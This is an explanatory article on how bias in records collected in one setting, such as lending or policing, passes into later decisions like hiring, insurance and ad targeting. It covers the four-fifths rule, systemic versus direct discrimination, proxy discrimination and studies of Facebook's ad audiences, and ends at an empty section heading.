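# How bias in one set of data becomes discrimination in another decision

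## How a bias in one set of records can reach a different decision

Organisations often base decisions about people on data that someone else collected for another purpose. An employer reads an applicant's credit report, which a credit bureau compiled for lenders. A court consults a risk score that a developer built from police arrest records. A welfare office searches old benefit files for signs of fraud. If the lenders, police officers or caseworkers treated some groups worse than others, their records may reflect that treatment. The later decision can then repeat it, even if the person deciding does not intend to discriminate and does not know the history.

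The source context is the setting that first produced the data, such as lending, policing or medical billing. The target decision is a later decision, in a different setting, for which someone reuses that data. People who build predictive models often use an existing dataset rather than collect their own, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) observe in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*.

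A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples. Each example pairs features with a label. Features are the pieces of information about a person that the model uses to make its prediction, such as an address, a degree or a missed payment. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether an employee stayed for a year. During training, the computer searches the examples for the combination of features that best predicts the label. The organisation then uses the model to predict outcomes for new people from their features. But much of the problem arises without any model. A manager who turns away everyone with an unpaid debt is also using a feature from another setting.

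A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

### A hiring rule and the four-fifths ratio

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for warehouse jobs, and that all 200 could do the work equally well. The employer buys their credit reports and hires everyone whose report shows no loan default. Some years earlier, lenders had charged members of group B higher interest than members of group A with the same income and repayment history, so more members of group B defaulted. As a result, the employer hires 50 applicants from group A and only 30 from group B.

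The usual American yardstick for a gap like this is the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, keeps in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text in EEOC (2024), one divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that did best:

- group A: 50 of 100, a rate of 0.5
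- group B: 30 of 100, a rate of 0.3
- ratio: 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

Enforcement agencies generally take a ratio under 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and 0.6 is well below that. By the guidelines, a ratio under 0.8 may not count if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants. A higher ratio may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

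How easily luck could explain a gap in hiring rates depends heavily on sample size. If both groups had the same underlying chance of being hired, a gap as wide as 30 against 50 out of 100 would turn up by luck less than once in a hundred times. With 3 hired out of 10 against 5 out of 10, the ratio is still 0.6, but luck alone would produce a gap that wide more often than not. From here on, adverse impact means that a group's selection rate is under four fifths of the highest group's rate and that the gap is statistically significant. This definition is somewhat narrower than the EEOC's wording.

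The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If a fraud check flags 2% of one group and 10% of another, the shares that pass unflagged are 98% and 90%. Their ratio is 0.92, which looks close to equal, although members of the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. The warehouse example assumed that the applicants were equally able, but a real employer rarely knows whether they are.

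### Discrimination without intent

Direct discrimination here means treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. The warehouse employer does not do this. If a rejected applicant from group B belonged to the other group and nothing else changed, the report would still show a default and the employer would still reject them. The lenders did discriminate directly, since they charged different prices to people whose files looked alike. The hiring decision is affected by systemic discrimination, a disparity between equally qualified people that comes from information shaped by discrimination elsewhere.

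Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal and unjustified effects. In the classic case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. According to *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the diploma had little to do with competence in those jobs, and the requirement discriminated against Black employees. Because the effects must also be unjustified, a court can find that a practice has an adverse impact and still rule for the employer. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, a worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Congress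 wrote this framework into the statute, so it would survive the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.

Models can produce the same pattern with people even less aware of it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) described to the EEOC the steps at which this happens. An employer who wants "good" employees has to choose a way to measure "good", such as long tenure or high sales, and each choice can affect protected groups differently. The examples used to train the model can also carry bias. If the firm's recruiters used to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on their decisions will mark such degrees down, because those decisions serve as the correct answers in training. The examples may also be too few. If a firm has employed only a handful of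 older workers in some role, and the ones who did well had unusual backgrounds, the model will mostly pick up the traits of successful younger workers.

A third weakness is coarse information. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may indicate very little about job skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so a firm that relies on reputation alone will more often overlook capable people from those groups. Firms may not seek better information, even where it exists, because it costs money and the university's name is free.

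Besides these ways for a model to be wrong, Barocas and Selbst describe models that are, in their phrase, "too good". Such a model correctly predicts a job-related trait that is unevenly spread across groups, often because of earlier exclusion. Making the model more accurate doesn't help the people it screens out, and an employer can defend it in court because it predicts well. Barocas and Selbst also consider employers who look for an innocent-looking substitute for race to hide their prejudice. They think this is technically possible but less of a worry, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from the extra effort.

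### Error, accurate record and misuse

"The data are biased" can describe three different situations. For example, a police file might show 30 arrests per 1,000 residents in group A and 60 per 1,000 in group B, and an agency might want to use it to predict who will commit offences. The invented figures below give three histories that would each produce this file.

| What happened | Offenders per 1,000 (A / B) | Arrests police made (A / B) | Arrests on file (A / B) |
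|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the data | 100 / 100 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 60 |
| Accurate record of an unfair world | 100 / 200 | 30 / 60 | 30 / 60 |
| Accurate data, wrong question | 100 / 100 | 30 / 60 | 30 / 60 |

In the first history, clerks recorded other people's arrests under the names of members of group B, perhaps because many people in the group share a few surnames. These entries are false, and correcting them removes the gap.

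In the second, offending really is twice as common in group B because, let us suppose, employers shut its members out of lawful work for a generation. Every entry in the file is true and its ratio for offending is right, so an auditor who checked it line by line would find no fault. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and stress that it exists even with perfect measurement and sampling. They illustrate it with image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the 500 largest US companies, and a page of results in that proportion would be accurate, but data cannot settle whether a search engine should show it.

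In the third history the two groups offend equally often, but police patrol group B's streets more heavily and catch 60% of offenders there, compared with 30% in group A. A planner could use the arrest file without distortion to count how many people the police had booked, but it would mislead anyone who used it to compare offending. This mismatch between data and question is the fault that reuse is most likely to create, because a file that suits its first purpose can still fail at the second. Suresh and Guttag give a medical example, in which prescribed pain medication is a poor measure of patients' pain if doctors respond differently to different patients.

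The last column of the table is the same in every row, so nobody can tell from the file alone which history produced it. Telling the histories apart requires outside evidence, such as surveys of crime victims or logs of where police patrolled.

The remedies differ too. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom recommends women. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because his labels are ratings that people assigned, and more ratings from the same people have the same bias.

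Real files usually mix the three, and the boundaries between them can depend on the question being asked. If a manager gives a low score to a disabled employee who performs as well as everyone else, the score accurately records the manager's opinion but not the employee's work. Suresh and Guttag's category of "measurement bias" spans the first and third rows of the table, since it includes both errors that fall more heavily on one group and labels that are poor proxies for what they are meant to measure.

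### Early statements of the problem

Lawyers had argued over neutral rules with unequal effects for decades before anyone applied the argument to data mining. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, an early survey, sorted the many complaints that journalists, regulators and scholars were calling discrimination. The most cited statement of the argument is from Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article that had circulated in draft since 2014. They argued that a model can inherit the prejudice of earlier decision-makers, reflect biases in society at large, or find "useful" regularities that are old patterns of exclusion. They included discrimination by others among the sources of bias, which is the central concern when data move between institutions. They also feared that Title VII would permit many such models because they predict well.

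In May 2016 the White House published a report on big data and civil rights, with case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice (quoted in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report*, 2016). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*, the report separated problems with the data that go into an algorithm from problems with the algorithm's inner workings. Besides historical and measurement bias, Suresh and Guttag's more detailed 2019 framework lists representation bias (too few examples of some group), aggregation bias (one model for populations that need different ones), evaluation bias (a test set or measure that does not fit the intended use) and deployment bias (people using a system in ways its designers did not plan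 for). These categories follow a single project from data collection to use, but several can apply at once when data move from one institution to another.

### The routes between settings

Bias in one set of records can affect a different decision in at least six ways, and a single system may involve several of them.

- A feature can carry it. The loan default in the warehouse example is a real event in the applicant's past, and unfair lending terms made it more likely.
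- A proxy can carry it. A proxy is a feature that predicts an outcome partly or wholly because it reveals membership of a protected group. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors and dropped it, Barocas and Selbst report, because residential segregation ties distance to race. Deleting the protected trait itself is a weak defence when such features remain, and the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone calls that kind of blocking ineffective.
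- A label can carry it. A developer who wants to predict crime may have only arrests to train on, so past police decisions become the standard of a correct prediction.
- Merged training data or a reused model can carry it. A developer may pool records from several settings, or start from a pretrained model, which is a model trained on broad data and then adapted to a particular task. Patterns from one setting then influence predictions in another. Even fair data can mislead after such a move: records that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the population or conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it.
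- A linked record can carry it. Record linkage means matching entries in separate databases that seem to concern the same person. A wrong match gives someone a stranger's history, and a correct match brings along whatever unfairness went into the other database.
- A shared score can spread it. When many employers buy the same vendor's score, a fault that would have cost an applicant one job can cost the same applicant all of them. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms algorithmic monoculture.

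## Neutral rules that pass on earlier discrimination

Economists usually measure direct discrimination, and an employer who applies one rule to everybody shows none. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) define a broader measure, total discrimination, as the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. It includes a direct part, which the decision-maker adds, and a systemic part, which can come through a person's skills as well as through the information in their file.

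### A criminal record and two employers

The police file described earlier was accurate but came from uneven enforcement. In each group of 1,000 people, 100 committed the same minor offence, but police recorded 60 of them in group B and only 30 in group A. If all 2,000 people apply for jobs and the groups are otherwise alike, an employer who rejects everyone with a record turns away 6% of group B and 3% of group A. This is not direct discrimination, because he would treat a member of group A with the same record in the same way. But 70 offenders from group A pass this check because they have no record, compared with 40 from group B.

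The comparison depends on the measure of qualification, which here is whether someone committed the offence. Among people who did, the employer rejects 60% of those in group B and 30% of those in group A, and he rejects nobody else. The whole 3-point gap therefore falls on the one tenth of applicants who committed the offence. The gap would disappear if people with the same police record were compared, because unequal policing has already affected the records. Qualification therefore has to be measured by something that the discrimination under study has not altered.

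*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) followed 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Police were 24 to 33% more likely to cite a driver from a racial or ethnic minority than a white driver traveling at the same speed. The researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Insurers typically raise premiums after a citation, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, so the difference in policing also affects what people pay for car insurance. The pattern may not hold for other drivers or states.

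Now add a second employer. He also rejects everyone with a record, but he turns away 10% of the group B applicants who have none. That is 94 of 940 people, so he rejects 154 members of group B, or 15.4%, and still 3% of group A. The gap is 12.4 points. To split it, one needs to know what each rule would do to each group:

| | Group A's files | Group B's files |
|---|---|---|
| Rule he uses for A: reject anyone with a record | 3.0% | 6.0% |
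| Rule he uses for B: also reject 10% of the rest | 12.7% | 15.4% |

Write r(rule, files) for a cell of this table, so that r(A, B) is the share of group B he would reject under the rule he uses for group A. At any given level of qualification, or averaged over levels that both groups share equally, the decomposition is:

- total = r(B, B) − r(A, A) = 15.4 − 3.0 = 12.4 points
- direct = r(B, B) − r(A, B) = 15.4 − 6.0 = 9.4 points
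- systemic = r(A, B) − r(A, A) = 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 points

The direct part compares two rules on the same files, and the systemic part compares two sets of files under the same rule. If the systemic part uses group B's rule instead, the direct part is 12.7 − 3.0 = 9.7 points and the systemic part is 15.4 − 12.7 = 2.7 points. Neither version is more correct, and Bohren and colleagues also offer the average of the two.

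The choice of reference makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot. If the employer ignored records in group A but rejected everyone in group B who had one, the gap would be 6 points, and the systemic share would be zero with one reference and half with the other. Anyone who reports such a split should therefore say which reference they used.

### How this differs from statistical discrimination

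The second employer may discriminate against group B because he dislikes it, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or he may reason that the group probably contains more offenders than the police have caught, and treat membership as a clue that an applicant has an undetected offense. This is statistical discrimination. Chicago Booth's *We’ve Been Underestimating Discrimination* recounts how Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea separately in the early 1970s. Statistical discrimination is a kind of direct discrimination, because changing the applicant's group would change the decision.

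In this example his reasoning would also be wrong. Of the 940 members of group B without a record, 40 (4.3%) are offenders, compared with 70 of the 970 (7.2%) in group A. Because the police caught more of group B's offenders, a clean record is better evidence of innocence in group B than in group A. An employer who used group membership accurately would therefore be more suspicious of group A when comparing people without records.

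Statistical and systemic discrimination can both start from the same unequal records, so people confuse them. Statistical discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats two people with identical files differently because of what he believes about their groups. With systemic discrimination, he treats identical files the same, but equally qualified people from different groups have different files. Statistical discrimination can rest on mistaken beliefs about a group. Systemic discrimination has no such inaccurate version, as Bohren and colleagues note, because it depends on how files and skills actually differ, not on what anyone believes about them. Hiding criminal records from the employer would end the 3-point systemic gap, but he might then use applicants' groups to guess who has a record, which is a worry about bans on asking about criminal records.

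### What matched résumés leave out

The standard field test for hiring discrimination is the correspondence study, a kind of audit in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the name, which suggests a race or sex. In a study from 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with typically white names drew interest from employers at a rate 50% higher than the same résumés with typically Black names, according to Chicago Booth.

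Such a test is good at finding direct discrimination. But if researchers sent matched pairs to the first employer above, he would reject both applicants when both had a record and accept both when neither did, so the measured gap would be zero however many pairs they sent. Matching the records removes the difference that produces the 3-point gap among real applicants. Statistical studies that control for criminal records, salary history or credit scores have the same limitation.

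Some studies of "systemic" discrimination use the same method as studies of direct discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters used the word for a correspondence study of large US employers. They found that the fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Bohren and colleagues object that studies using matched résumés measure direct discrimination, even when it is widespread within an institution.

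Researchers who have estimates of the total and the direct part can subtract to find the systemic part. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024), a statistical paper, applies this method to annual earnings. It estimates the total for Black workers at $3,740 less a year and the direct part at $2,230, which leaves about $1,510, or 40%, as systemic. The direct part can include the effects of any relevant differences between workers that the data omit, so such estimates need care.

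An experiment gives firmer control. Bohren and colleagues use what they call an iterated audit, which measures direct discrimination at two successive decisions and how the result of the first affects the second. For example, even a slight bias in awarding internships can matter a great deal if the second employer hires only former interns, but it does not affect his decision if he ignores internships.

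### Lost experience in the car trade

The first field experiment concerned entry-level jobs at national automotive firms, a sector that the researchers chose because earlier work had found its racial gap in callbacks to be the largest. They sent four fictitious applications to each vacancy. Two carried a typically white name and two a typically Black one, and within each pair one applicant had held a related job and the other had not. All were high-school graduates with some automotive training. The October 2024 draft gives these callback rates:

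| | White name | Black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Discrimination was much greater among applicants without work experience than among those who had already held a job. Experience also raised callback rates by 9.5 percentage points across both groups. An applicant who is denied a first job because of discrimination therefore also misses out on the experience that would have helped most in getting a second.

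The researchers asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to a job offer. Their answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it, with no significant difference by race. The researchers also counted the openings in each local market, and the median was eight.

The number of openings matters because applicants can try again. A rough calculation treats every application as an independent chance with a 55% conversion rate. With one opening, 14% of white beginners and 7% of Black beginners would get a first job. With eight openings, the figures are 70% and 45%, a gap of 25 points. With forty, nearly everyone gets a job and the gap shrinks to about 5 points. The systemic part of the gap in second-round hiring should therefore be largest in mid-sized markets, as Bohren and colleagues find. At the median market, total discrimination in the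 second round was nearly double the direct part, so a matched audit of experienced applicants would have missed almost half of the total.

The callback gap among beginners is solid evidence of direct discrimination. The "almost half" figure is less certain because the researchers assembled it from callbacks, managers' recollections and counts of job advertisements, rather than by following workers through two rounds of hiring. It also depends on how much smaller the racial gap is for experienced applicants, and that difference is significant only at the 10% level in their regressions, which have 1,001 observations. The researchers picked the sector for its large gap, so it may not represent others.

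### Recommendation letters in science and engineering

Unlike experience, which is easy to put in a table, letters of recommendation can differ in countless ways, so the researchers did not try to estimate the effect of each phrase in the second experiment. They had ChatGPT write letters for fictitious candidates in mechanical engineering and computing, giving it the same details for a man and a woman. The men's letters were more formal, more positive and more likely to describe the candidate as taking the initiative. One letter described Matthew as "independently" leading projects, while Emily's described her as "reliably" developing and maintaining software.

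They then recruited 296 hiring managers with experience of such jobs. For each of four candidates, the managers rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the candidate for the next stage, and gave an expected hourly wage. They had a reason to answer honestly, since the researchers would use the ratings to match them with real applicants. Some candidates were men with letters written for men, some were women with those same letters but with the name and pronouns changed, and some were women with letters written for women.

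Women with women's letters scored 28.6% of a standard deviation below men with men's letters on hiring likelihood, and 31.4% below on wages. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely ratings spread.) When women had the men's letters, the gap was small and not statistically significant, so an ordinary audit would have found no bias against women. Comparing the two groups of women shows that having women's letters instead of men's lowered their scores by 26.6% of a standard deviation on hiring and 42.7% on wages. For wages, this systemic effect is larger than the total gap because managers slightly favoured women over men when the letters were the same.

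It remains unclear which features of the letters influenced the managers. When the researchers controlled for the amount of language about ability, leadership, standing out and initiative, the gap barely shrank. They could detect the features' combined effect only because they had swapped whole letters.

The experiment shows that managers respond to such differences. It doesn't measure how large the differences are in ordinary hiring, because the researchers checked that a few sample letters showed the bias and then asked ChatGPT for more in the same style. Evidence on letters written by people is mixed. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) examined real letters from the academic job market for economists and found that women received fewer letters stressing ability and more "grindstone" letters, which stress hard work. But PsyPost's *Study challenges the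 conventional wisdom about anti-women gender biases in STEM* reports a synthesis in which nine studies of academic letters showed women receiving equally strong or stronger ones.

### Correcting for a biased file

In all these examples, equally able people have different files. Bohren and colleagues call this the informational source of systemic discrimination. When the file makes one group look better than it is, a decision-maker who knows about the bias can in principle adjust for it. The first employer could overlook half of the records in group B, which would bring both rejection rates to 3%. But he would then treat people with identical records differently because of their group, which is direct discrimination in the other direction. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a similar case with men and women, in which equal treatment at the second stage leaves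 the earlier discrimination in place.

People seem to correct very little even when they have the facts. In May 2022, Bohren, Hull and Imas ran a test, registered as *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (2023), in which 208 hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs. Some Black applicants had less experience, in proportion to the discrimination documented in an earlier field study. The researchers told the managers about that study and how the differences in experience had come about. Bohren and colleagues report in the 2023 version of their paper that the managers still rated these applicants about 0.2 standard deviations below the white applicants, and that nearly all of the gap was systemic, meaning it came from the differences in experience.

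In a laboratory experiment in the same version, the researchers assigned workers to groups at random, so there was no reason to think the groups differed. They then biased the performance scores by group and told the assessors exactly how. Assessors who saw the scores corrected for only some of the bias. A second set of assessors, who saw only the first set's assessments, made no significant correction. So attaching a warning to a dataset may achieve little unless someone also changes the numbers or the rule.

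Sometimes a manager cannot correct a score for earlier discrimination because the score is missing rather than too low. In another laboratory experiment, recruiters picked 64% of men and 36% of women with similar scores, and hiring managers saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had picked that worker. Among high scorers, managers hired men at a rate 24 percentage points higher than women. Bohren and colleagues attribute 15 of those points to direct discrimination and 9 to the missing scores, which are the systemic part. Among low scorers, the systemic part was −4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, though the negative sign makes sense because low scorers can benefit when managers don't see their scores. A manager who wants to be fair to strong candidates has to obtain the missing information.

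### Who chooses the measure of qualification

Every figure so far depends on how the researcher defines "equally qualified". Bohren and colleagues show how much the definition matters with an invented example. A nurse takes a patient's family history, and a doctor reads the notes and decides whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists look for racial discrimination.

The first economist gives the doctor identical notes for Black and white patients and finds a slight bias against white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds a slight bias against Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms and the doctor only partly corrects for this. The third compares patients who have the same actual cancer status and finds a large bias against Black patients, who are less likely to know whether their parents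 or grandparents had cancer. None of the three has made a mistake. Their results differ because they hold different things equal, and so count different parts of the history as discrimination.

At one extreme, a researcher can define qualification as everything in the file, which leaves no systemic discrimination because total discrimination then equals direct discrimination by definition. At the other, she can assume everyone is equally qualified from the start, so the entire gap between groups counts as discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a similar assumption in its simulations, where true skill is independent of group and only perceived skill differs. That assumption is reasonable for studying how bias spreads through a ranking, but it isn't evidence that two real groups have the same skills today.

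The choice is hardest when earlier discrimination lowered someone's skill. Suppose 100 people from each group start out equally able. A college that discriminates in admissions trains 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Only trained people can do a certain job, and a firm hires all of them. If "equally qualified" means able to do the job now, the firm's total discrimination is zero. If it means equally able before college, total discrimination is 20 points, all of it systemic. Bohren, Hull and Imas call this source technological because the difference lies in what people can do rather than in what their files show.

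A critic can fairly say that this makes the concept elastic, because a researcher can get a larger number by choosing an earlier starting point. The framework does not prevent that, but it requires researchers to state their starting point, which older studies often left implicit. Researchers also still dispute some starting points. For example, they disagree about whether a gap in experience is discrimination when it results from women choosing jobs with flexible hours partly because of how they were raised. Bohren and colleagues leave this question open.

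The best measure depends on what one wants to know. Present ability to do the job is the natural measure for judging whether a firm's rule wrongly screens people out, and the one that fits the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. An estimate of how much discrimination has harmed a group over a lifetime has to start from an earlier point, because present ability would hide much of the loss. A large loss on this second measure does not by itself show that the last firm in the chain did wrong. Whether that firm does wrong by making earlier victims worse off is a moral question, known as the problem of compounding injustice.

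How researchers measure qualification can greatly change how much discrimination they find. The economists Erik Hurst, Yona Rubinstein and Kazuatsu Shimizu studied why Black men in the United States held fewer jobs that involve a lot of analytical work. They attributed about half of the gap to differences in skills and half to discrimination, Chicago Booth reports. A researcher who measures qualification by present skills will count only the second half as discrimination. One who starts before school will also count any part of the skill gap that unequal schooling caused.

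Discrimination can affect even how hard people work. In another experiment by Bohren and colleagues, two companies paid participants according to how hard they appeared to work, but one paid members of a randomly chosen group less for the same effort. Members of that group expected this and worked less, so they also earned less from the company that treated everyone alike. Because that company's information about their lower effort was accurate, the way to close the gap was to change what the other company paid rather than to interpret that information better.

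## Proxies: how combined data reveal a protected trait

A feature can carry traces of past treatment, and it can also hurt a group by revealing who belongs to it. Suppose, as in an example from *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020), that the law bars a car insurer from using sex, and men make more claims than women. Buying clothes at a men's shop will then predict claims, although clothes have no effect on driving. Developers use such proxies when they cannot observe what they want to know, or cannot afford to. As *The Proxy Problem* (Sloan and Warner, 2019) points out, one part of a person's life can then affect another that seems unconnected.

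### What makes a feature a proxy

An exact definition comes from two legal scholars, Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. Proxy discrimination occurs when both of these conditions hold:

- a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms members of a protected group
- the practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it has that uneven effect

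Many features that differ between groups meet only the condition about harm. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, gene variants that greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because people who join are relatively likely to have such cancers in the family, so it reveals something about their genes. The insurer is therefore using a proxy for genetic information, but probably not for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already took race into account, as long as other data, such as income and access to health care, explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

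To illustrate the distinction, suppose 1,000 people borrow money, 200 of them in group B, and 80 members of group B and 80 of the others have a prepaid phone plan. The table shows the share who default in two hypothetical cases.

| | Prepaid plan | No prepaid plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is only a proxy** | | |
| Group B | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 10% |
| All borrowers | 15% | 11.4% |
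| **Plan is an ordinary predictor** | | |
| Group B | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 10% |
| All borrowers | 20% | 10% |

In both worlds, a lender who looks at all borrowers together will find that prepaid customers default more. Where the plan is only a proxy, the difference disappears within each group, since it arose only because prepaid customers are more likely to be in group B. Where the plan is an ordinary predictor, the difference stays at 10 percentage points in both groups. Rejecting prepaid customers turns away 40% of group B and 10% of everyone else in either world, so the lender cannot tell from the gap in rejections which world it is in. France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR (2026), likewise warns that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, a term that in its view implies a judgement about norms and context.

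A feature that is not a proxy can still pass on an earlier wrong, as the loan defaults in the warehouse example did.

Proxy discrimination used to be mostly deliberate. After US laws in the mid-twentieth century barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many instead refused to serve predominantly Black areas, a practice called redlining. Prince and Schwarcz are mainly concerned with firms that discriminate by proxy without intending to. Such a firm knows only that a feature predicts claims or defaults, and may not know why.

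### Why deleting the trait does not remove it

Suppose the phone plan is only a proxy. If the lender's data included a group membership column, a model would learn that group B defaults at twice the rate of everyone else and would give the phone plan no weight. If the lender deletes that column, group B's higher default rate remains in the labels, so training gives weight to any feature that is more common in group B, because such features now improve the prediction. The phone plan then appears to have an effect of 3.6 percentage points (15% against 11.4%), all of it due to the missing column. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

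The severity of the problem depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. One example from Prince and Schwarcz is the gene for Huntington's disease, which causes the illness by itself, so no other information can make it redundant. A model without access to genetic tests will predict better if it uses family history or visits to a support group's website. More data makes these substitutes more accurate.

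Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have found it hard to measure care directly, so a car insurance model can predict risk better by inferring a driver's sex. Devices that record sudden braking now measure care more directly, and as these recordings become more common, the model gains less from inferring sex. Similarly, if a job requires tall people but the applicants' records omit height, a model might infer sex from the films people watch and use it to predict height. If the records include height, the films no longer help.

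Extra data can increase or reduce the use of proxies. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" only where a banned trait predicts the outcome and no neutral data capture the same information more directly. If the trait has no link to the outcome, proxy discrimination cannot occur, although a disparate impact still can.

### How weak clues add up

A single feature rarely identifies a group well, but several together can. In our example of 1,000 borrowers, 20% belong to group B, and the prepaid plan is four times as common in group B as outside it (40% against 10%). We then add shopping data from another company, which show that customers of a certain supermarket are five times as common in group B as outside it (50% against 10%). We also assume that, within each group, having the plan is unrelated to where someone shops.

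| Known about the person | In group B | Not in group B | Chance of being in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Prepaid plan | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Supermarket | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Both | 40 | 8 | 83% |

The general rule uses odds, the number of people in the group divided by the number outside it. The starting odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Each independent clue multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so the two clues give 0.25 × 4 × 5 = 5, a probability of 5/6. Another independent clue with a ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 95%. A firm that buys both the phone company's and the supermarket's files can identify some members of group B well, although neither file is enough on its own.

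The example assumes independence between having the plan and using the supermarket. If the same people do both because the two firms operate in one neighbourhood, the second file adds little. Even with independence, only 40 of the 200 members of group B have both features. The model's predictions are fairly certain for those 40 and much less certain for the rest.

Regulators and researchers combine clues in this way on purpose. A method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, uses a person's surname, address and census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. It does better than methods that use only the surname or only the location, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used BISG in an analysis of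 car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

Modern lending models use far more than a name and an address. Model-risk staff at the US bank Wells Fargo describe datasets with thousands of predictors, from which software creates hundreds more in the hope of tiny gains in accuracy. They warn that nobody with knowledge of the subject then reviews each variable, so proxies for protected traits can go unnoticed (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms*).

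### Advertising audiences built from a customer list

A lawsuit gave researchers a rare chance to test the effect of removing information from a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over discrimination in housing advertisements. Under the 2019 settlement, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. Its algorithm could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

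Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions of the tool the same lists and compared the results. For gender, they drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, each with a different share of men, and ran the same search engine advertisement to every resulting audience. When the list contained only women, the advertisement reached an audience that was 96.1% women with the ordinary tool and 91.2% women with the version that did not use gender as an input. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. The pattern for age was much the same.

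This is strong evidence that the tool used proxies for gender. The researchers had chosen the people on each list by gender, and those people had little else in common, so the tool had to rely on behaviour that reveals gender to find similar users.

The results for race are less certain because Facebook did not report who saw an advertisement by race. The researchers estimated how many people from large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina were in each audience. When they started from 10,000 Black voters, the version with deleted inputs included about 62% of the large Black list and 12% of the white one. When they started from white voters, it included about 36% of the white list and 10% of the Black one. Most members of these audiences were on neither list, so their race was unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

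They also acted as an employer who wants more people like its current staff. They identified 11,000 Facebook employees from email addresses and used them to build an audience for a job advertisement. The people who received the advertisement were 88% men, compared with 54% when the audience was built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of recipients in the first case and 15% in the second. This test is weaker evidence of proxies because Facebook's staff also share professions and locations, which the settlement allowed the tool to use. Some of the skew may have come from these permitted similarities, as 47% of the deliveries went to California.

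Even when the researchers used the balanced audience built from random Americans, Facebook showed advertisements for supermarket jobs to a group that was 72% women and advertisements for artificial intelligence jobs to a group that was 66% men. Facebook's delivery system chose who saw each advertisement, so removing bias from the audience tool alone would not have corrected this imbalance.

### Phones, email addresses and credit

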